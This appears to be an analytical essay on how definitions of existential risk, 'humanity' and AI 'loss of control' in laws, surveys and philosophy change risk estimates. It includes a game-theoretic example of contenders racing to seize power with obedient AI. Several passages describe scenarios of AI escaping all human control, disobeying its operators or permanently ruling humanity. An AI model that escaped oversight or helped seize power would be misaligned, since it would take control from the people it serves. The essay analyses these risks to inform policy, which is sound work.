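The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale.

The first is much narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's definition because it leaves out permanent dictatorships and unrecoverable collapses. A disaster that leaves ten thousand survivors doesn't count unless they later die out. The second clearly covers a disaster that kills eight billion people, whatever happens to the survivors.

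It is harder to tell whether a dictatorship meets the second definition. A regime that keeps nearly everyone in misery badly harms civilisation if civilisation consists of the people who live in it, but if it consists of science, technology and institutions, the rulers might preserve most of it for themselves. Under either reading, a dictatorship with comfortable citizens and a booming economy has arguably set back only self-government. The Act directs federal officials to assess both kinds of risk, so they would have to prepare for a massacre whether or not an elite would survive it, although its survival would change how they classify the risk.

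California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, does not use the word "humanity" in its main test. It defines a catastrophic risk from an advanced AI model partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading the control of its developer or user. If the ten thousand used such a model to design their virus, the killing would meet this test whatever they planned for the future, and the death toll would be about 160 million times the threshold.

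The same count misses a bloodless takeover, because a ruler could permanently take away eight billion people's say in their future while injuring fewer than 50 of them and damaging hardly any property. The law also treats the loss of a village the same as the loss of almost everyone, since both exceed its threshold of 50 people. These limits are reasonable in a law about what companies have to report and prevent, but they make its term "catastrophic" a poor substitute for "existential".

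Surveys of experts have used death counts too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees a summary of the others' views between rounds. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a study of this size by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Experts in that study gave a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than \$100 billion in financial losses, so a massacre on that scale would count, and so would a large enough stock-market crash.

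A survey can define how bad a catastrophe must be by comparing it to another event instead of giving a number of deaths. In 2022, a survey asked 327 computational linguistics researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed. Most people expect a nuclear war to leave survivors, so an event could be this bad even if an elite survived in bunkers. A permanent dictatorship could also count, if one thinks it would be as bad as the war.

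### Outside of anyone's control

Much of the official writing about AI is about control rather than deaths. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, compared definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreed meaning. One of these definitions, from a statement that experts from universities and AI companies signed in Shanghai in 2025, is that AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks". The International AI Safety Report, which a large international group of experts writes for governments, defines it in nearly the same terms and adds that there is no clear path to regaining control.

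AI that obeys a single dictator doesn't fit the description, however badly everyone else lives, because the word "anyone" means that control by one person is enough. The inclusive reading is rarely this explicit about the minimum number of people. By the same standard, control is lost if AI escapes all human direction, even if it looks after everybody well.

Other wordings also leave out people who use obedient AI to seize power. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities for AI safety, refers to systems that come to operate outside of "human control", but a system controlled by a dictator is still under human control. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers AI that disobeys its designers or operators, pursues goals they did not intend, or otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". An AI system that helps its operator seize a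 country when asked does none of these things, although it harms a great many people. If its developer had secretly made it loyal to himself, the bill might cover it for disobeying its other operators, but not for what he used it to do.

Wording that covers only loss of control is sometimes deliberate. People who write about loss of control usually want to isolate the danger that AI will act against the wishes of everybody who made it, and other rules can deal with its misuse. The wording becomes a problem when readers take a low probability of losing control as reassurance about humanity's future in general.

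Stix and colleagues proposed a scale with two dimensions: persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop, and severity, or how many people an event affects and how badly. Their highest grade, "Strict LoC", is for events that are as severe and permanent as possible, such as the extinction of humanity as a whole. Below it is "Bounded LoC", for events that cause great suffering but that people could still contain, perhaps at great cost. An escaped AI that killed all but ten thousand people, and that no one could ever stop, would be too permanent for Bounded LoC but just short of the example for Strict LoC. Stix and colleagues did not mean the boundaries to be exact. They left out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, and they used economic damage as a rough measure to place scenarios on the scale. On that measure, an AI that took all decisions out of human hands and tripled the size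 of the economy might rank very low.

OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closer to the majority reading than any of these official texts. It commits OpenAI to ensuring that highly autonomous AI benefits all of humanity, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. A single ruler who used AI to make everyone rich might meet the first commitment but would still break the second. Ten thousand people who used it to kill everyone else would break both, however happy their descendants were, because the people the AI was supposed to benefit would be dead.

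The charter is a promise about how to behave, so it doesn't have to specify when a concentration of power becomes undue, let alone catastrophic. A company that controls the most capable AI already has a lot of power. Someone could accept the whole charter and still give the inclusive answer to AI Impacts' question.

### How the same beliefs produce different probabilities

Several people have put the danger from AI at about 10%, but they were not all talking about the same event. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and gave this more than a 10% chance within a decade. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance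 of human extinction at 10% or more. If ten thousand people survived, neither prediction would have come true, strictly speaking. The expert panel's 10% would be unaffected, because it concerns about a million deaths. In AI Impacts' survey, whether such an outcome counts depends on how each respondent understood the question.

News reports often blur these differences. Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control could lead to extinction or leave everyone alive but powerless.

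To see how much the wording can matter, imagine a forecaster with these beliefs about this century. There is a 2% chance that uncontrolled AI will kill everyone within a few months, and a 2% chance that ten thousand people will use obedient AI to kill everyone else just as quickly. There is a 5% chance that a few people will use obedient AI to rule everyone else permanently, and a 3% chance that AI will permanently rule all of us. Otherwise, things will go reasonably well. Most people would stay alive in the two cases of permanent rule, but the forecaster considers the loss of power as severe as extinction.

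| Event | The forecaster's probability |
|---|---|
| AI kills all humans | 2% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 2% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 4% |
| AI operates outside of anyone's control | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, on the inclusive reading | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, on the majority reading | 12% |

The forecaster can honestly give any of these answers without changing their mind about what will happen. If one person says 5% and another says 12%, they may expect the same future and disagree only about whether humanity has kept its power when just a few people hold it. They may also read the question the same way but disagree about how bad a comfortable dictatorship would be, or whether anyone might eventually overthrow it. Or they may expect different futures.

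Two people who both put the existential risk from AI at 10% may agree less than their answers suggest. One may fear that nobody will be able to control advanced AI, and the other that the wrong people will. Making every AI system perfectly obedient to its owner would cut the first person's estimate to nearly zero, but might raise the second person's.

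## Proposals for settling what humanity should mean

Two people who both put existential risk at 10% could find out whether they agree by settling what the figure measures. They could keep the inclusive reading of "humanity" and use other terms to condemn elite-only outcomes. Alternatively, they could make the definition refer explicitly to the majority, drop "humanity" and speak only of expected value, or replace the single term with several narrower ones. Published work supports parts of each approach, but little of it discusses small elites, so much of the case for each must rely on arguments made for other purposes.

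### Keep the inclusive reading and condemn the elite in other words

On this approach, if ten thousand people killed everyone else and founded a happy civilisation, they would have committed the worst crime in history without causing an existential catastrophe. No author has proposed exactly this approach, which combines Greaves's broad sense of "humanity" with Bostrom's view that calling something an existential catastrophe doesn't settle how bad it is overall.

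The best argument for this proposal is that we already have words for what the ten thousand do, such as murder, genocide and tyranny, and most people understand them far better than a term from 2002. "Existential catastrophe" can then be reserved for the loss of the long future. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the concern that people already use the term too loosely, for disasters that would leave most of humanity's potential intact. The post suggests a separate category, "non-existential trajectory changes", for smaller lasting losses, and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

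In practice, whether a disaster is classed as existential often affects how much money goes to preventing it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) objects that Bostrom's scheme downgrades every disaster it does not class as existential, and quotes his phrase "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy" for the kind of giving he wanted to discourage. If the killing of eight billion people is classed as non-existential, also calling it an atrocity may not attract much funding to prevent it.

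A defender can answer that this is a fault in how people set priorities and should be corrected there. Ord would devote some resources to preventing large disasters because they make a later existential catastrophe more likely. That reason applies to the ten thousand's crime only so far as it endangers the future, so the defender also has to say that we should prevent mass murder for the victims' sake. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it means that a funder needs a second list of priorities, and people who study existential risk have mostly worked from one.

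### Write the majority into the definition

The case for the majority reading is clearest in a story by Torres. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) contrasted Bostrom's definition, which is normative because "potential" depends on what we value, with the objective definition of existential risk as a threat to our species' survival. Each definition gives the wrong answer in some cases. The objective one counts our slow evolution into a better species as a catastrophe, which Torres called the Problem of Good Extinction.

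In the Problem of Bad Extinction, which is the opposite case, somebody copies the mind of a religious extremist into a computer. The copies multiply, make themselves superintelligent, destroy humanity, settle the cosmos and live happily. If potential means what transhumanists usually take it to mean, intelligent life has fulfilled its potential, so this is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. If the killers are the children of the ten thousand instead of the copies, the scenario becomes the massacre, and the objective definition no longer helps because the killers belong to our species.

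Torres tentatively proposed naming the victims in the definition. An existential catastrophe would be one that strikes everyone everywhere, for all later generations, where "everyone" means "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This handles the case of the extremist, since we care about ourselves and not about the copies. It works less well for the ten thousand, who belong to the current population and survive, so the catastrophe doesn't strike everyone. Whether the definition applies also depends on who "we" are, because the population that the ten thousand care about is doing very well.

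One could fix this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently prevents most people from surviving, faring well or having a say in the future. None of these authors proposes this wording. The massacre would count because most people would not survive, a cruel dictatorship because they would fare badly, and a kind one only because they would have no say in the future.

Any line is open to the objection that it is arbitrary. If the line is set at half, a plague that kills 4.1 billion of eight billion people counts and one that kills 3.9 billion doesn't, though the world might recover equally well from both. Every definition has this problem, and Greaves was content to leave her own threshold vague. Still, ten thousand survivors out of eight billion would fall far below any line that people are likely to draw.

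The word "permanently" is harder to defend. If it applies to individuals, it excludes nothing, because death is always permanent for the person who dies. If it applies to the population, the loss stops being permanent once the killers have enough children to replace the dead.

The definition must also specify which people it counts. If it counts everyone who will ever live, the killers' descendants are the majority, so the verdict is the same as on the inclusive reading. If it counts only people alive at the time, it misses some clear catastrophes. For example, an otherwise harmless virus might leave everyone unable to have children. The last generation might still live long, comfortable lives and govern itself well, so humanity would end without anyone then alive losing life, welfare or a say.

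If humanity means only the people alive at the time, whether a disaster counts as existential also depends on when it happens. A million years from now, a trillion people might live on many planets. If eight billion of them lived on Earth and all died, that would be 0.8% of humanity, while the same number of deaths today would be all of it.

The best reply is to give the definition two parts. An event would be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed most of the value of the future, or if it took life, welfare or influence from nearly everyone alive. This definition classifies both the virus and the massacre correctly. The drawback is that a plague that killed 95% of people would count even if the world fully recovered. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the last 1% will think such a plague should not share a name with extinction, though most of the people whom Schubert and colleagues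 asked without prompting might not object.

### Drop "humanity" and count expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition already avoids the word "humanity", and Greaves thought that speaking directly of expected value was less confusing than speaking of potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* goes further and argues that people who care about the long-term future should stop treating existential catastrophe as the only thing to prevent.

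Its main example is a world where terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the value of the future if we avoid it, with $x$ for forming the government and $b$ for not forming it. The change in expected value is

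$$(P_x-P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x-K_b)$$

The first term is the gain from lower existential risk, and the second is the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. If the future without the government is worth 100, the first term is $0.01\times100=1$ and the second is $1\times(95-100)=-5$. The government makes things worse by 4, but it is still the better choice under maxipok, because the only criterion is the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

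Such a government's effect is too small to be an existential catastrophe but large enough to justify rejecting the government, so nobody has to decide whether humanity still exists, or still has its potential, under its rule. Treating existential catastrophe as a yes-or-no category would do little harm if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless. The paper gives reasons to doubt this, including that a lasting dictator could produce a future almost anywhere between those extremes and that groups with different values might divide up space among themselves. A commenter on the forum post *Against maxipok* replied that Bostrom had offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right.

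*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that people work on "grand challenges" instead of existential risks. These are challenges where the decisions at stake could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, a far lower threshold than Greaves's 50%. But on the total view, a massacre whose perpetrators are as likely as we are to create a good future removes only about 0.002% of expected value, one-fiftieth of the lower threshold. The massacre would qualify if it reduced the chance of a good future from 50% to 49.95%. A drop at least that large is almost certain, but the eight billion deaths themselves would still contribute very little to whether the massacre qualifies.

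The answer depends on how one measures value, and people disagree about that. Cremer and Kemp thought that abstract definitions can hide this disagreement. Bostrom made his attachment to advanced technology explicit, so readers could reject it, whereas "value" seems neutral until someone has to quantify it. Cremer and Kemp also warned that numbers make guesses look scientific, especially when the probabilities are tiny and poorly known.

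A defender could reply that the disagreement is about value, and that analysts should therefore publish more than one figure. For the massacre, an analyst could report a loss of about 0.002% on the total view and more than 99.99% if only the welfare of people now alive counts. Readers would learn more from those two figures than from being told whether the event is an existential catastrophe, although rights are hard to include in any such figure.

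### Use a separate term for each outcome

Several authors recommend some version of naming extinction, collapse, dystopia and disempowerment separately instead of looking for a single term to cover them. Convergence Analysis asks people who mean extinction to say "extinction". Sienicki and Sienicki separate the outcomes most sharply, and insist that avoiding one doesn't show we have avoided the others. Cremer and Kemp offered some evidence that the single term misleads people, noting that news reports repeatedly described Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

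Others keep one term and narrow it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recognised that philosophers also include collapse and dystopia, but proposed that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of extinction, because most of the debate about AI concerns extinction. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) chose extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. They also called an unstoppable AI system that transforms the Earth "misaligned" only if it makes the Earth unsurvivable for the human species. A system that served one dictator forever but kept people alive would not be misaligned in this sense, though they noted that a different threshold might suit other purposes.

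Greaves considered how far one could define existential risk without using terms of value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had each suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Some scientific settings discourage open talk of values, so this kind of definition could help existential risk be considered there. It would also work differently when people disagree about what is valuable.

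Greaves wasn't convinced by either point. Scientists could study particular events, such as an AI system locking in a regime, in neutral terms and leave others to decide which events are worth studying. A descriptive definition lets people agree on which events are existential catastrophes while disputing how bad they are. An evaluative one moves the dispute to which events qualify, since everyone agrees that existential catastrophes are terrible. She saw no clear advantage either way. The only purely descriptive definition anyone had offered was premature extinction, which she thought too narrow.

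She did see some use in adding descriptive detail, since it directs attention to the cases that matter most in the real world, though whoever chooses the detail has to rely on their own beliefs about which cases those are. A more specific definition is more informative but covers fewer cases.

None of the four terms covers a case in which the ten thousand kill everyone else and their descendants live well. That outcome is not extinction, lasting collapse, dystopia or disempowerment, even though 99.9999% of humanity dies. Covering it would require another term for mass death, such as "global catastrophe".

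Some of the terms also involve value judgments. As Cremer and Kemp pointed out, nobody can identify a dystopia without deciding what is morally valuable, and "disempowerment" again raises the question of whose power matters. The best way to avoid this problem is to state the share of people affected, for example by replacing "the disempowerment of humanity" with "the permanent loss of political influence by 99% of people alive". Forecasters could check most of that, though not whether the loss is permanent, without anyone having to agree on what humanity is.

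Even with separate terms, a funder would have to compare a 1% chance of extinction with a 5% chance that 99% of people lose their influence. Leaving that choice to funders may be fairer than hiding it in a definition, but only if somebody can hold them to account.

### Who decides what humanity's potential is

Cremer and Kemp thought that far more people should be making this choice. They argued that the dominant way of studying existential risk, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", combines the beliefs that there is value in moving beyond present human forms of life, that we should maximise total welfare, and that the far future matters most. Each is a minority view. In a survey they cited, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family that includes total utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp expected most people to find it strange that, under Bostrom's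 definition, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major new technology is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp borrowed a definition of an elite from the political theorist Hélène Landemore: a group with decision-making power whose members would be unlikely to be picked in a random draw from the population. By that standard, they called the field elitist. Most of its researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from a few very rich donors. When they republished the work as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), they added that the approach suits elites who contribute to existential risk.

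Cremer and Kemp objected to the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity would first reach safety and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. They argued that we can't tell which threats to remove until we have some idea of what they threaten. They also asked who "we" are in Ord's claim that a place of safety would give us time to think.

Cremer and Kemp wanted to separate the science from the ethics. Some researchers would study what could cause global catastrophes and extinction, while others would study whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are worth having. The scientific work could go ahead before the ethical questions were settled, because people with very different values agree that extinction is worth avoiding. For questions beyond extinction, Cremer and Kemp proposed surveys, a more diverse group of researchers, and assemblies of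 ordinary citizens to judge the field's recommendations. They expected citizens to reject any plan to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

One commenter on Cremer's forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* objected that the paper never mentions how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. The majority reading has the same problem with the distant future, since an assembly of people alive today represents a tiny share of those whose lives it affects. A small group of philosophers also represents a tiny share, though, and an assembly is harder for one outlook to dominate.

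Another reader thought that much more ordinary values lead to similar priorities. Someone might want eight billion unmodified people to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and give each future person only 1% of the weight of a living one. Since 100,000 years is about a thousand lifetimes, the future would still count for ten times as much as the present. If the ten thousand killed everyone else and were as likely as we are to achieve that future, the loss would be about a tenth of the total, well below Greaves's 50% threshold. So a person can reach the inclusive verdict without caring about space or digital minds.

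The same reader couldn't tell what "democratising" research would involve, and doubted that Cremer and Kemp wanted randomly chosen citizens to carry it out. The paper is clearer about democratising policy.

Cremer also wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, mainly because they feared offending funders. Several funders replied in the comments that such criticism would not count against anyone, and some offered to pay for more of it. That is to their credit, but critics who depend on the goodwill of the people they criticise are still in a weak position.

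### Funding, power grabs and the incentive to take over

The definition can change which of two projects a funder ranks higher. The forecaster from the last section gave a 5% chance to permanent rule by a few people with obedient AI, and a 3% chance to permanent rule by AI itself. One project would halve the first risk, and another, at the same cost, would halve the second. On the majority reading, the first project removes 2.5 percentage points of existential risk and the second removes 1.5. On the inclusive reading, the first removes none, unless the rulers would also waste the future.

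Whether "humanity" means everyone or a small elite matters mainly when the rulers are kind or competent, and someone who judges by expected value can avoid choosing between the two readings. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends spreading power widely in the institutions that will govern advanced AI, and keeping would-be dictators away from their design, whether or not the alternative would be an existential catastrophe.

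A definition that tolerates rule by a few may also give people a reason to try to be among the few. This argument is an inference from the definitions, and none of these authors makes it in full. In an invented example, two contenders both want to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If neither tries to seize power, there is an 80% chance that things go well under shared control. If only one tries, it succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise everyone dies. If both try, each has a 40% chance of winning, and there is a 20% chance that their war kills everyone. The table gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe as one contender would judge it.

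| Whose permanent rule this contender accepts | Neither tries | Only this contender tries | Only the rival tries | Both try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own but not the rival's | 80% | 90% | 0% | 40% |
| Either's | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Nobody's | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A contender who trusts only itself should try to seize power whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, trying raises the contender's chance of what it considers a good outcome from 80% to 90%, and if the rival tries too, from zero to 40%. If both reason this way, each ends up with a 40% chance, when both could have had 80% by holding back. A contender who would accept either ruler should let whoever is ahead take over. Only a contender who counts any permanent rule by a few as a catastrophe has no reason to try to seize power.

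Critch and Krueger suggested that letting many different groups share in overseeing AI could weaken the incentive to race. For example, if shared control raised the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 95%, a contender that trusted only itself would do better not to race, provided its rival didn't race either. It would still race if it expected the rival to.

People who simply want power won't consult a definition of humanity before seeking it. But they need helpers, at least until AI can do that work, and some helpers may join because they believe they are preventing something worse. As a precedent, Cremer and Kemp noted that the threat of sudden nuclear war served to justify giving the American president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. They also criticised Bostrom's suggestion that some future technologies might require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, because an aspiring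 autocrat could use it.

Because the majority reading counts only permanent losses, it leaves someone seeking power one excuse, which is that they can promise to hold it only until the danger has passed. Cremer and Kemp observed that emergency powers are often meant to be temporary but then stay in force.
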